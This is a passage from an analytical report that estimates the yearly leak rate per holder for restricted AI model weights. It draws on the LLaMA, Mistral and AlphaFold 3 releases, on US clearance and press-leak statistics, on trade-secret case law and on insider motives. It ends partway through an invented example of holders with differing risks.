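The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, a number needed to estimate a leak rate. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. It is unclear from the report whether all 4,000 had the files by 3 March. Meta later spoke of more than 100,000 requests for access, but that figure doesn't show how many were approved, and it covers a much longer period than the first week.

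The leak rate can be calculated for several possible numbers of holders. The 95 per cent intervals below use the method for a single leak.

| People with access for all seven days | Holder-years before the leak | Estimated rate per holder per year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 19 | 5.2% | 0.13% to 19% |
| 4,000 | 77 | 1.3% | 0.03% to 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 192 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 1.9% |

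The middle row is the most natural starting point, but its figure of 4,000 people for seven days is probably wrong in two ways. Meta approved applications one at a time, so many researchers must have received the files partway through the week. If approvals came at an even pace, the average recipient had held the weights for three and a half days, and the estimated rate doubles to 2.6 per cent. The figure also counts only researchers, some of whom will have put the files on shared servers. If two colleagues could open each researcher's folder for the whole week, there were 12,000 holders, and the estimate falls to about 0.4 per cent.

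These corrections are large, but the interval is much wider than either. At 1.3 per cent, a new tier of 100 holders would have a 73 per cent chance of a leak in its first year. At the ends of the interval, the chance would be 3 per cent and 99 per cent.

A more basic problem is that the calculation applies a rate observed over one week to a whole year. This is valid only if a holder is as likely to leak the weights in the tenth month as in the first few days. Someone who applies for access in order to publish the files has no reason to wait, and public demand for a copy is likely to be greatest just after the announcement. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA both leaked within about a week. If nearly all the risk comes at the start, it makes more sense to estimate the risk per recipient than per week. One leak among 4,000 recipients gives each a 0.025 per cent chance of leaking, so a tier of 100 would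 have a 2.5 per cent chance of ever leaking, instead of 73 per cent in the first year alone.

The LLaMA release can't be used to tell which calculation is closer to the truth, because the weights leaked after a week and no later risk could be observed. The real pattern is probably a mixture of the two. Computers can be hacked and people can change jobs at any time during a containment period, so some risk must continue after the first weeks. Measuring that risk would require data from releases that did not leak in their first weeks.

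### An employee of an early customer

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked more slowly and from a much smaller group. On or about 28 January 2024, somebody uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. The model impressed testers, and some guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a copy with weights rounded to fewer bits.

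Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. According to VentureBeat, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said that the leaked copy was watermarked. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. With so few customers to question, Mistral might have found the source without the watermark. Meta had shared LLaMA with thousands of recipients, and it named nobody when reporters asked about the model.

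Mistral gave the weights to a customer, and one of the customer's employees, whom Mistral may never have vetted, leaked them. If Mistral had five customers with a hundred holders among them, and those holders had the weights for the full four months after training finished in late September, they had accumulated about 33 holder-years, so one leak gives a rate of 3 per cent per holder-year. With two customers and ten holders at each, the same leak gives 15 per cent. Both sets of numbers are invented, since Mensch gave no count, but they show that a leak from a small tier can imply a rate at least as high as LLaMA's.

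The uploaded copy was compressed, but it performed well enough to attract wide attention, and somebody soon converted it back to a larger, unquantised format. Users evidently didn't need the precision lost in rounding, which the conversion could not restore.

Mistral reacted mildly. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, there was no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". An employee who knew this might have expected few consequences, so the case is weak evidence of how often people would leak weights that a developer was clearly determined to protect.

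### AlphaFold 3 as the longest test

Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced the release of the model's code and weights for academic use in a note dated 11 November 2024 on *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*. The code is public, but researchers must request the weights through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* form, giving their name, country, organisational email address and, if there is one, their organisation's website. Google aims to answer within two or three working days and grants access at its sole discretion.

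The terms allow non-commercial use by universities, research institutes, charities, journalists and public bodies. Recipients may share the weights only within their own organisation, and may use only weights received directly from Google. Every file contains an identifier unique to the request, and Google may keep the form and time-stamped download records to investigate violations. Each copy can therefore be traced to its recipient, although the identifier might not survive deliberate tampering.

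The permission to share within an organisation makes holders hard to count. According to Boston University's instructions to its researchers, applicants state on the form whether they intend to give colleagues access, so a single approval can cover a whole laboratory. The University of Virginia's computing service is stricter. It leaves the weights out of the shared software, makes each user submit a separate request, and tells users to keep the file in an unshared directory. An approval there may add only one researcher and the system administrators to the holders. Google could therefore know exactly how many requests it approved, and its estimate of the number of holders could still be wrong by a factor of several.

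Google DeepMind's request form doesn't give the number of recipients either, so any estimate of the leak rate has to assume one. If an average of 1,000 people had held the weights from November 2024 to October 2026, they would have accumulated about 1,900 holder-years. If none had leaked the weights, the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate would be about 1 in 630 per holder-year. LLaMA's estimated rate of 1.3 per cent would imply about 25 leaks over the same period. With 10,000 holders and no leak, the upper bound would be about 1 in 6,300.

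It is uncertain whether AlphaFold 3's weights have leaked. A copy of the public model repository of LocalFold, a project that runs protein models in a web browser, dated 4 September 2026, lists a 265-megabyte export labelled AlphaFold 3, compressed to about 5 bits per weight. The page describes the repository's contents as unsuitable for further training and notes that licences differ between directories. The entry alone does not establish whether these are Google's restricted weights or, if they are, whether Google agreed to their publication, which would mean they had not leaked. Without evidence on either point, AlphaFold 3 cannot be counted as a leak or a non-leak, and a developer should treat "no leak" as an assumption.

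The label needs checking because other groups have published models of the same design. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, a page posted by the same account two days later, offers seven of them in AlphaFold 3's file format. OpenFold distributes another, under a licence that permits commercial use, to anyone who answers a few questions. Google DeepMind also runs a free hosted service for non-commercial users, with a more limited choice of molecules. Biologists without access to the restricted weights therefore have several legal alternatives, so a leak of those weights would give the public less than the LLaMA leak did. If the AlphaFold 3 weights have not leaked, that is only weak evidence about whether a model with no substitutes would leak.

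Companies, which the licence excludes, may have the strongest reason to want Google's own weights. A company that obtained a copy from an academic collaborator would have good reason to keep it secret, and Google could use the identifier only if it saw the file. Two years without a public leak would therefore be compatible with a fair amount of private copying.

### Releases that nobody writes about

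News of a leak spreads within hours, but a restricted release that doesn't leak attracts no attention. A list of cases drawn from news reports will therefore consist almost entirely of leaks, and a leak rate calculated from it will be too high. Thefts that never become public are also missing from the list, which lowers the estimate. For a developer who cares mainly about public leaks, the missing releases that didn't leak matter more than the missing thefts.

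OPT-175B and the largest version of GPT-2 may be examples of restricted releases that did not leak. When Meta defended its handling of LLaMA, it told Vice that it had shared previous large language models in the same way. One of these was OPT-175B, from 2022. OpenAI shared the largest version of GPT-2 with research partners in 2019 before publishing it that November. To count either as a release that did not leak, a developer would need to know how many people had the weights and for how long, and check that no copies were circulating.

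Small restricted releases provide little evidence about the leak rate, even if nothing leaked. If 50 people at OpenAI's partners had GPT-2 for six months without a leak, that would be 25 holder-years, enough to rule out only rates above 12 per cent per holder per year. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-2 in stages, so its partners may have behaved differently from people with a permanently restricted model.

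A release with many holders and no leak would greatly lower the estimated leak rate. Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 holders for a week, and LLaMA, with 4,000 for a week, together give two leaks in 96 holder-years, or 2.1 per cent per holder per year. Adding AlphaFold 3 would lower the combined rate to 0.1 per cent if it had 1,000 holders and no leak, and to 0.01 per cent if it had 10,000. Combining the three assumes their holders were equally likely to leak, which is doubtful because the models differed in public demand and in how their developers protected them.

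The choice of rate affects the size of a tier just as much. A developer who wants three years of containment and accepts a 10 per cent chance of a leak could admit one holder at the first of these rates, 35 at the second and about 335 at the third. The second and third rates differ only in the assumed number of people who have AlphaFold 3, which Google could at least begin to estimate from the request forms it keeps.

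## What classified information and trade secrets show

There have been too few restricted releases of model weights, with too little data on how many people held them, to establish the leak rate per holder. Governments and companies have trusted far more people with secrets, and for much longer. The United States has the best data for estimating a rate. It publishes counts of the people who hold security clearances, which allow them to see classified information after a background investigation, and researchers there have catalogued the clearance holders known to have betrayed that trust.

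### Known spies per person with a clearance

Between 3 and 5 million people have held American security clearances at most times since the mid-1980s. GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress, put the number at about 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding NSA and CIA employees. GAO's *Information and Personnel Security* gives 3.2 million for the end of 1987, after the Defense Department had cut back on clearances. The total had grown to 4,917,751 by October 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. Federation of American Scientists (2018) reports a peak of 5.1 million and a fall to just over 4 million by the end of the 2016 fiscal year.

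The number of known offenders comes from Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, a study for the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later, and 37 of the 67 held a clearance when they began. If 4 million people held clearances on average over those 26 years, the rate is

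37 / (26 × 4 million) = 37 / 104 million = 0.36 per million person-years

The rate would be 0.47 per million a year if clearance holders averaged 3 million and 0.28 if they averaged 5 million, so using a rough head count makes little difference. In the 1980s, 50 clearance holders began spying over ten years, which by the same calculation is 1.25 per million a year.

At 0.36 per million, a developer who wanted three years of containment and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a leak could allow about 48,000 holders. That estimate is far too high, partly because the numerator counts only people whom the authorities identified, and some spies escape notice for decades. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them. The numerator also leaves out carelessness and hacking, which count towards p.

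The rate also excludes former clearance holders. Six of the other 30 recent offenders had lost their access and used classified information that they remembered or had kept. Including these six raises the rate only to 0.41 per million.

### Leaks to the press

Posting weights online is more like giving a secret to a newspaper than selling it to a foreign government. Only seven of Herbig's 209 cases are leaks of this kind, because she mainly counts people the government prosecuted. A better numerator is the number of referrals, which are leaks that agencies report to the Justice Department as possible crimes. The Federation of American Scientists published the department's figures for 2009 to 2015, which range from 18 to 55 a year and total 278. The Federation considers them a fair guide to the number of separate leaks.

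An average of about 4.7 million people held clearances over those seven years, for a total of 33 million person-years and a rate of 8.4 leaks per million person-years. That is more than 20 times the rate for known espionage and about twice the rate that Grimes derived from exposed conspiracies.

Referrals then rose sharply. The Project On Government Oversight's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* gives 120 for 2017, 88 for 2018 and 71 for 2019. Agencies reported slightly more leaks in those three years than in the seven years to 2015. Referrals in 2017 were nearly seven times those in 2015, although the number of clearance holders had hardly changed.

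A former CIA official told The Intercept (2021) that one reason for the rise was the frequency of leaks about the investigation into Russia. Some of the rise may also reflect a greater readiness to report leaks, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence introduced new reporting rules in its directive *ICD 701* (2017). But a sevenfold change in two years among much the same people suggests that leak rates depend heavily on how much outsiders want the secret. A developer can't assume that a tier with few leaks while its model was obscure will still have few once the model becomes famous.

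### Counting only people with access

Many people with clearances see little or nothing worth leaking. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counts people who had passed the investigation separately from those who had access to classified information. Dividing the 71 referrals of 2019 by three different head counts gives three different rates.

| People counted on 1 October 2019 | Number | Leaks per million person-years | Largest tier for a 5% risk over three years |
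| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone eligible for access | 4,243,937 | 17 | 1,020 |
| Those with access | 2,949,756 | 24 | 710 |
| Those with access to Top Secret information | 1,251,958 | 57 | 300 |

The bottom row assumes that every leak came from someone with Top Secret access. That is surely untrue, but the known spies suggest that it is not an unreasonable assumption. Top Secret holders were 42 per cent of the people with access in 2019, but 26 of the 37 known clearance holders who began spying after 1990. If their share of people with access was similar throughout that period, they spied at about three times the rate of people with lower clearances. They had been through stricter vetting, but they also had more valuable information to sell.

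A Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to every Top Secret file. The most sensitive intelligence goes into compartments, each with its own list of authorised readers. GAO's *Data on Employees Affected by Federal Security Programs* (1986) counted 138,245 federal employees with access to compartmented information, about 6 per cent of the 2.2 million with clearances. Most of the 138,245 presumably had access to only a few compartments. To estimate how likely a particular secret is to leak, one has to know how many people were on its list.

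The number of people who received the leaked information is public in the case of Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor. In June 2009 the CIA released an analysis of North Korea's nuclear plans to 95 named analysts, including Kim. A Fox News reporter published its main points the same day, and Kim later pleaded guilty to leaking them.

Ninety-five people with access for one day make 0.26 holder-years. One leak in that time implies nearly four leaks per holder per year, which is absurdly high for analysts in general. The estimate is inflated because the case is known only through the leak. Agencies circulate a great many such reports, and nearly all of them stay out of the press. A proper rate would include the readers of all these reports, but nobody has published that total.

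The holders of a single restricted model are easier to analyze because they all have the same file. Their closest counterparts in government are people with regular access to something worth leaking, so 57 per million is a better starting point than 0.36. One reason it may be too high is that an intelligence analyst reads thousands of documents a year, any of which might prompt a leak, while a researcher may hold only one restricted model.

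### Bletchley Park's public silence and its spy

Bletchley Park, where Britain read German coded messages during the Second World War, is the standard example of a large group that kept a secret. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak. The British public learned of their work only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it. Earlier accounts in Polish and French had attracted little notice.

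Nine thousand people kept quiet for the 29 years after the war, which makes 261,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. By the rule of three, having no leaks in that time is compatible with any rate up to about 11 per million person-years. So even this famous record doesn't show that these people were more discreet than people with American clearances. The figure of nine thousand also overstates how many people could have given the secret away, because staff worked in separate sections and knew little about the others, and many never learned what their own work had contributed.

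The Soviet Union had known about the codebreaking since the war, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. The British didn't notice at the time, and he confessed only in 1964. If 9,000 people had worked there for all six years of the war, that would be 54,000 person-years, and one known spy would give a rate of about 19 per million person-years. The true rate must be higher, because the staff was much smaller for most of the war.

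Bletchley Park went three decades without a public leak after a silent theft, and nobody could have inferred the theft from that record. For a developer who fears one particular adversary, that is a failure. The public silence is also less impressive than it looks, because outsiders didn't know there was anything to ask about, whereas people who want a restricted model know that it exists and often know which laboratories have it.

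### Mass disclosures by one person

Computer networks have made it possible for one person to copy a whole archive. Three Americans did this between 2010 and 2023.

| Person | People who could reach the material | What the person released | How investigators found the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chelsea Manning, army intelligence analyst (2010) | Between half a million and 3 million users of a military network, by press estimates | Over 700,000 documents | A hacker in whom Manning had confided reported her |
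| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor (2013) | About 1,000 system administrators | A large archive on surveillance programmes | He named himself |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician (2022–23) | Not public; at most the 1.25 million or so people with Top Secret access | Military and intelligence documents, posted to a chat group | Online posts and account records |

Herbig describes how easily Manning got the files out. She carried rewritable CDs labelled as music into a secure room in Iraq, copied whole databases onto them and hummed along as if listening. Supervision at the base was lax, and she had installed forbidden software on her work computer to help her search for files. Weights are at least as easy to take, since a holder can copy one known folder without searching.

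The estimated leak rate per person depends heavily on how many people had access. If half a million people could reach Manning's network for five years, one disclosure on that scale implies a rate of 0.4 per million person-years. Snowden was a system administrator, and the NSA's director at the time, Keith Alexander, said the agency had about 1,000 of them. Using 1,000 in Grimes's formula instead of the NSA's whole staff multiplies his rate by 30, to about 1 in 8,000 per person per year. This figure is more relevant to the administrators of a laboratory server.

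Teixeira shared classified documents with friends in a small online group, where they stayed for months before other users spread them more widely in April 2023. The government seems not to have noticed until then. Informal sharing of weights can become a public leak in the same way.

Snowden came forward, and investigators caught the other two through evidence they had left, rather than by working down a list of people with access.

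### How often investigators trace a leak

Fear of being caught might deter deliberate leakers, but American investigators have rarely been able to make that threat credible. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department. Herbig reports that the department investigated 26 of them, identified suspects in 14 (9 per cent of all referrals) and indicted nobody.

The Justice Department explained that most referrals contained too little information to start an inquiry. It told Congress that the most common gap was "a failure to identify all those with authorized access to the information", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

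Before deciding whether the FBI should investigate a leak, the Attorney General requires the answers to the Justice Department's eleven standard questions, according to MuckRock's *The 11 questions the Justice Department wants answered in leak cases*. Fox News dates the list to 1969, when FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved it. The fourth question is whether the information came from a specific document, and the fifth is how widely officials had circulated it.

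The completed answers in CIA (2003) show how little the reply can help. After newspapers named Valerie Plame as an undercover officer, the agency wrote in answer to the fifth question that her covert role "was widely known throughout the Intelligence Community". The investigation that followed led to a White House official's conviction for obstructing it and lying, but nobody stood trial for the leak itself.

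A long list of people who had access takes a lot of work to check, even when investigators have one. In 2012 a contractor at the FBI's laboratory, Donald Sachtleben, told a reporter about a bomb that the CIA had seized in Yemen. A year later the FBI had interviewed 550 people and still couldn't prove who was responsible. It identified Sachtleben only after obtaining the records of 20 telephone lines used by the Associated Press and its reporters.

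A university or an AI company has no power to do that. It can keep logs of who opened the folder, but if twenty people opened it in the week before a leak, the logs alone don't show which of them passed it on. The difficulty of finding one leaker among many suspects also affects how holders behave before a leak.

Prosecutions have become more common since 2009. Sales (2015), in *Can Technology Prevent Leaks?*, counted ten Espionage Act cases against leakers since 2005, nine of them under President Obama. There were two in the preceding three-quarters of a century. The nine prosecutions equal about 3 per cent of the 278 leaks referred from 2009 to 2015. Sales saw no comparable fall in the number of leaks.

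Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, finds that the chance of indictment for a leak is close to zero. He argues that this is partly a choice, because the executive branch's own senior officials benefit from leaking to test ideas, explain policies or win arguments with rivals. A developer gains nothing from unauthorised copies of its weights, so if he is right, it might deter more people than the government does by always pursuing leakers. However, Meta publicly named nobody for the LLaMA leak, which gives some reason to doubt that developers would do this.

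### What courts expect of people who keep trade secrets

Companies have to share drawings, recipes and source code with suppliers and customers, much as developers share weights. American law protects such information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that has shown its secret to hundreds of outsiders may therefore have to persuade a court that it was still secret.

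The best-known American judgment on this is *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Inc. v. DEV Industries, Inc.* (1991), from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. Rockwell made printing presses and gave outside machine shops detailed drawings of the parts it wanted made. Two of its former employees went to a competitor, DEV, and when Rockwell sued, DEV turned out to have about 100 of Rockwell's drawings.

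Rockwell kept the original drawings in a vault, stamped them as confidential, and made its 200 engineers and all its suppliers sign confidentiality agreements. But its handling of copies looked careless. Engineers and suppliers could make their own, and Rockwell let suppliers keep the drawings after they had finished the work. Even shops that had bid for a job and lost could keep them. According to DEV, tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault.

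In *Rockwell Graphic System v. DEV Industries* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for DEV without a trial, finding that Rockwell had done too little to keep its drawings secret. The Seventh Circuit reversed. A company does not forfeit protection by showing a secret to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose, under a duty of confidence. Judge Richard Posner also pointed out that precautions cost money and slow down work, so taking every conceivable one would waste resources. A jury had to decide whether Rockwell had struck a reasonable balance. It later found for Rockwell, and the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Graphic Wins Injunction* reports an award of $2.67 million and an order that DEV return the drawings.

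A Delaware court had reached a similar result in *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls* (1975). Data General sold minicomputers and supplied circuit drawings to customers who wanted to do their own repairs. The drawings were marked confidential, and the customers agreed not to use them for manufacturing. Digital Computer Controls bought one of the machines second-hand, obtained the drawings with it and built a competing computer. The court held that the drawings were still a trade secret even though customers had copies, because Data General had imposed those restrictions.

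AT&T fared less well in the dispute over its Unix operating system. It had licensed the source code widely to universities and companies, on condition that they keep it confidential. The University of California, Berkeley, had developed its own version and published a large part of it, which it considered free of AT&T's code. When a small company, BSDi, began to sell a system based on Berkeley's release, AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories (USL) sued. In *USL v. BSDi* (1993), a federal judge in New Jersey refused to halt sales while the case continued, because he could not tell from the evidence which trade secrets, if any, the published code contained or whether they were still secret. The parties settled the following year.

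The courts in these cases considered the terms on which people had received the secret and, in the Unix case, whether someone had already published it. A large number of recipients did not decide any of the cases by itself. A developer with a signed licence from each of 1,000 recipients can probably still claim trade-secret protection in an American court. But that protection is almost no evidence that the weights will stay private, because the legal test is whether the owner acted reasonably. A jury found that Rockwell had done so even after a competitor had obtained 100 of its drawings.

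Trade-secret cases don't supply a leak rate either because, like news reports about leaked models, they arise only when something has gone wrong.

### How holders of weights differ

The evidence from government is still useful if we can tell whether researchers who hold model weights are likely to leak more or less often than people with clearances. Five differences between the two groups matter most.

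| Feature | Classified information | Trade secrets | Weights under a research licence | Effect on the leak rate for weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties | Prison, though prosecution is rare | Damages; sometimes prosecution | Loss of access; possible damages | Raises it |
| Vetting | Background investigation, repeated during a career | Ordinary hiring and contracts | One check of an application | Raises it |
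| Compartments | Most people see a small part | Suppliers often see a few parts | Every holder has the whole model | Raises it |
| Form of the secret | Documents and knowledge | Documents and knowledge | A file | Lowers it for talk, raises it for hacking and mistakes |
| Court orders | Cannot recall published secrets | Can stop a known competitor | Cannot reach anonymous downloaders | Raises it a little |

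The difference in penalties between leaking classified information, which can lead to prison, and leaking model weights, which may only breach a licence, probably matters less than it seems. Manning received a 35-year sentence and served about seven years, and Teixeira received 15 years. But Kim's sentence was 13 months, and most leakers are never charged. If Sales is right that a surge of prosecutions brought no matching fall in leaks, the threat of prison had a limited deterrent effect. A researcher who posts weights still risks losing their job and reputation, and perhaps being prosecuted for trade-secret theft, a federal crime in the United States since 1996.

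The case for repeated vetting is stronger. Herbig finds that half of the people who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, by which time many would have been years past their first background check. A licence application records a researcher's affiliation on one day, so it can't show that the researcher will be in debt, aggrieved or working for someone else two years later. Still, all 37 spies with clearances had passed an investigation, so vetting reduces the rate but doesn't bring it near zero.

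Compartments are harder to apply to model weights. A manager can give each of ten machine shops the drawings for one part of a printing press, so that no single shop can give away the whole machine. But most research on a model needs all of its weights, so giving each laboratory a tenth of the file would protect the model but prevent most of the research. Each new holder therefore has access to everything, like Snowden, and the leak rate for ordinary clearance holders is too low to use as a guide.

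Their form is the only difference that clearly makes weights easier to protect than other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the methods and know-how behind AI models. Know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and an employee can give it away by accident over dinner. Weights are a discrete file that a developer can keep on a few secured servers, and nobody could leak a model's 405 billion numbers from memory.

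The leak prosecutions give a rough idea of how far the classified leak rate might overstate the rate for model weights. In four of Herbig's seven cases (Kim, Sachtleben, the former CIA officer John Kiriakou and the Pentagon analyst Lawrence Franklin), the information was simple enough to pass on in a conversation or a short message. Only the other three involved handing over documents or files in bulk. If the same proportion held for all leaks, more than half of the classified rate would have no equivalent for weights. Seven prosecuted cases are far too few for a reliable correction, but it is hard to dispute that the correction should be downward.

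Gated download loses part of this advantage because the file sits on recipients' storage instead of the secured servers that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind. Counts of American spies leave out hacking and accidental publication, and referrals of press leaks were not meant to measure either.

Court orders do little to prevent a first leak, but they change who would want to cause one. DEV had to return Rockwell's drawings and pay for having used them, so a company tempted to steal a competitor's designs has to consider that it might lose whatever it gains. That threat works against a drug company that would use restricted weights to build a visible product, but an anonymous user who wants the model on a home computer or a foreign intelligence service can ignore it.

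Four of the five differences make the leak rate higher for weights than for classified information, and the fifth raises it in some ways and lowers it in others. The few figures from AI releases are consistent with this. LLaMA's estimated rate of 1.3 per cent is about 230 times the rate of 57 per million for people with Top Secret access, although much of the gap may exist because Meta hurriedly gave thousands of people access.

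Referrals varied so much between 2015 and 2017 that the rate for people with Top Secret access could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100 per million. If a developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak over three years, it could have 1,700 holders at the lowest rate or 170 at the highest. A developer that can't offer government-style vetting and control should plan for fewer, unless it has evidence that its own holders are unusually safe.

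## Why holders leak, and how their risks depend on one another

The formula for a tier's leak risk, 1 − (1 − p)^(nt), assumes that every holder has the same leak rate, that the developer knows this rate, and that no holder affects another. Real tiers break all three assumptions, which can change the result a little or a lot, depending partly on why weights leak.

### Seven routes to a leak

Herbig's study of American spies distinguishes motives such as money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, coercion and a wish for recognition, and allows for several at once. Holders of weights can have any of these motives. They can also cause a leak unintentionally, through carelessness or a hacked account.

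Money is the obvious motive, but it is unclear how much stolen weights are worth. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that some governments might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, then gives reasons to doubt it. A thief with fewer chips than the developer could not profitably sell access to the model, and could learn little from the weights about how the developer trained it. If freely available models are only a few months behind, a buyer can also wait for them to catch up. That last reason doesn't apply to a restricted model with no public substitute, so such a model may be worth more than a better-known chatbot.

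Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed one of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets by an employee. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to the indictment, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*, a technology company in China paid him $14,800 a month from June that year, plus a bonus and stock, and he didn't tell his supervisors. He then founded his own company in China to build systems for training large AI models, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office.

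A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

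Ding took documents about hardware and software, not weights, but a holder of weights could act similarly. His uploads began before the alleged payments did, so a check for outside income when he started uploading would have found nothing. He had no reason to publish the files, because they were worth most to a company whose competitors didn't have them. Holders who leak for money will therefore usually cause silent thefts.

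Such cases are becoming more common in American courts. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* cites about 1,500 federal trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before and the most in at least a decade. In one of them, xAI alleges that an engineer took confidential information about Grok, its chatbot, then cashed in shares worth millions of dollars and left for a rival. The figures cover every industry, and nobody knows how many employees had access to the secrets, so we can't calculate a leak rate for AI companies from them.

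Unlike a seller, a holder who believes that the model should be open can achieve their aim only by leaking it publicly. Edward Snowden, for example, leaked secrets out of conviction. Banerjee thinks that "hacktivists" might publish stolen weights for ideological reasons, but that governments would be unlikely to, because admitting the theft would harm them diplomatically. Somebody with such convictions may have posted LLaMA, but this is a guess, since nobody has publicly identified the person who did it.

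A grievance can lead to either kind of leak. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks in 2016, and prosecutors argued that he wanted revenge after disputes with colleagues and managers. Other leakers want to impress people or share something they enjoy, as Jack Teixeira and the "over-enthusiastic" employee behind the "miqu" leak perhaps did. Such people may not want to harm the developer or expect the file to spread.

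Governments recruit insiders too, as Cuba did with Kendall Myers of the State Department. They can also coerce a holder, for example by threatening relatives who live under their control, and no check of the holder's character would reveal that danger. There is little public evidence that a state has recruited an AI company's employee. The espionage case against Ding failed. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They argued for keeping him in custody because he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. But National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities have not publicly established any role for a foreign government, and the allegations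 are unproven.

Holders can leak weights through carelessness, without anyone recruiting them. If the reports about Llama 3.1 405B are right, it leaked because someone left a repository public. Hackers can also exploit researchers' habit of downloading unfamiliar files. Claw Times reports that a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, the model hub, spread malware that stole data from people's computers. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, though the security company HiddenLayer thought the number might be inflated. Malware like this could copy the weights directly or steal the password that gives access to them.

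The seven routes don't all grow at the same speed as a tier grows.

| Route | Usual result | How the risk grows with the number of holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Silent theft | In proportion at first, then more slowly, because each buyer needs only one copy |
| Conviction | Public leak | In proportion, or more slowly if would-be leakers leave it to one another |
| Grievance | Either | In proportion for personal disputes; suddenly if the developer angers the whole tier |
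| Status or enthusiasm | Informal sharing, sometimes a public leak | Unclear: a widely held file impresses fewer people, but holders may guard it less |
| Recruitment or coercion by a state | Silent theft | More slowly, because a state can concentrate on the easiest target |
| Carelessness | Either | In proportion, or faster if the developer has less time to help each recipient |
| Hacked account | Either | In proportion for malware that spreads at random; more slowly for an attack on one chosen laboratory |

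These are reasoned guesses, since nobody has measured any of the seven separately. If they are roughly right, a developer who fears a public leak should worry about every additional holder. A developer who fears a particular government gains less from halving the number of holders, because the government may need to get the weights from only the least secure laboratory, which may well be in the half that remains.

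### A few holders can cause half the risk

Suppose that 990 holders each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, and ten others each have a 1 in 100 chance. On average, the 990 would cause 0.099 leaks a year and the ten would cause 0.1. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 per cent, and the ten riskier holders, who are 1 per cent of the total, account for about half of that risk.

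With unequal holders, the chance that everyone keeps the weights private for a year is the product of their separate chances:

leak probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For small rates this is close to 1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), which depends only on the sum of the rates, which is the number of holders times their average rate. In the example the average is 1.99 in 10,000. If all 1,000 holders had that rate, the risk would be 18.0 per cent instead of 18.1. So as long as holders act independently, the spread of their rates hardly matters, and a developer who knows the average can use the original formula.

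Because some holders are much riskier than others, how much a developer can reduce the risk depends heavily on whom it excludes. Excluding the ten riskiest holders would lower the chance of a leak from 18 to 9.4 per cent, while excluding ten of the others would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the riskiest holders are hard to identify. Ding, for example, had worked at Google for about three years when he began copying files.

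The spread also makes the average hard to estimate from a small trial. If the developer first gave the weights to 50 of the 1,000 holders, chosen at random, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the trial would include none of the ten. In that case, even a perfect measurement of the trial's leak rate would give 1 in 10,000, half the true average.

### Why the average worsens as a tier grows

Developers usually start with researchers they know or whose institutions they trust, then consider applicants with weaker references. If the vetting works at all, each new group is riskier than the one before, so the average leak risk per holder rises as the tier grows.

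As an invented example, suppose the first 100 holders have a rate of 1 in 10,000, the next 400 a rate of 1 in 5,000, and the last 500 a rate of 1 in 1,000.

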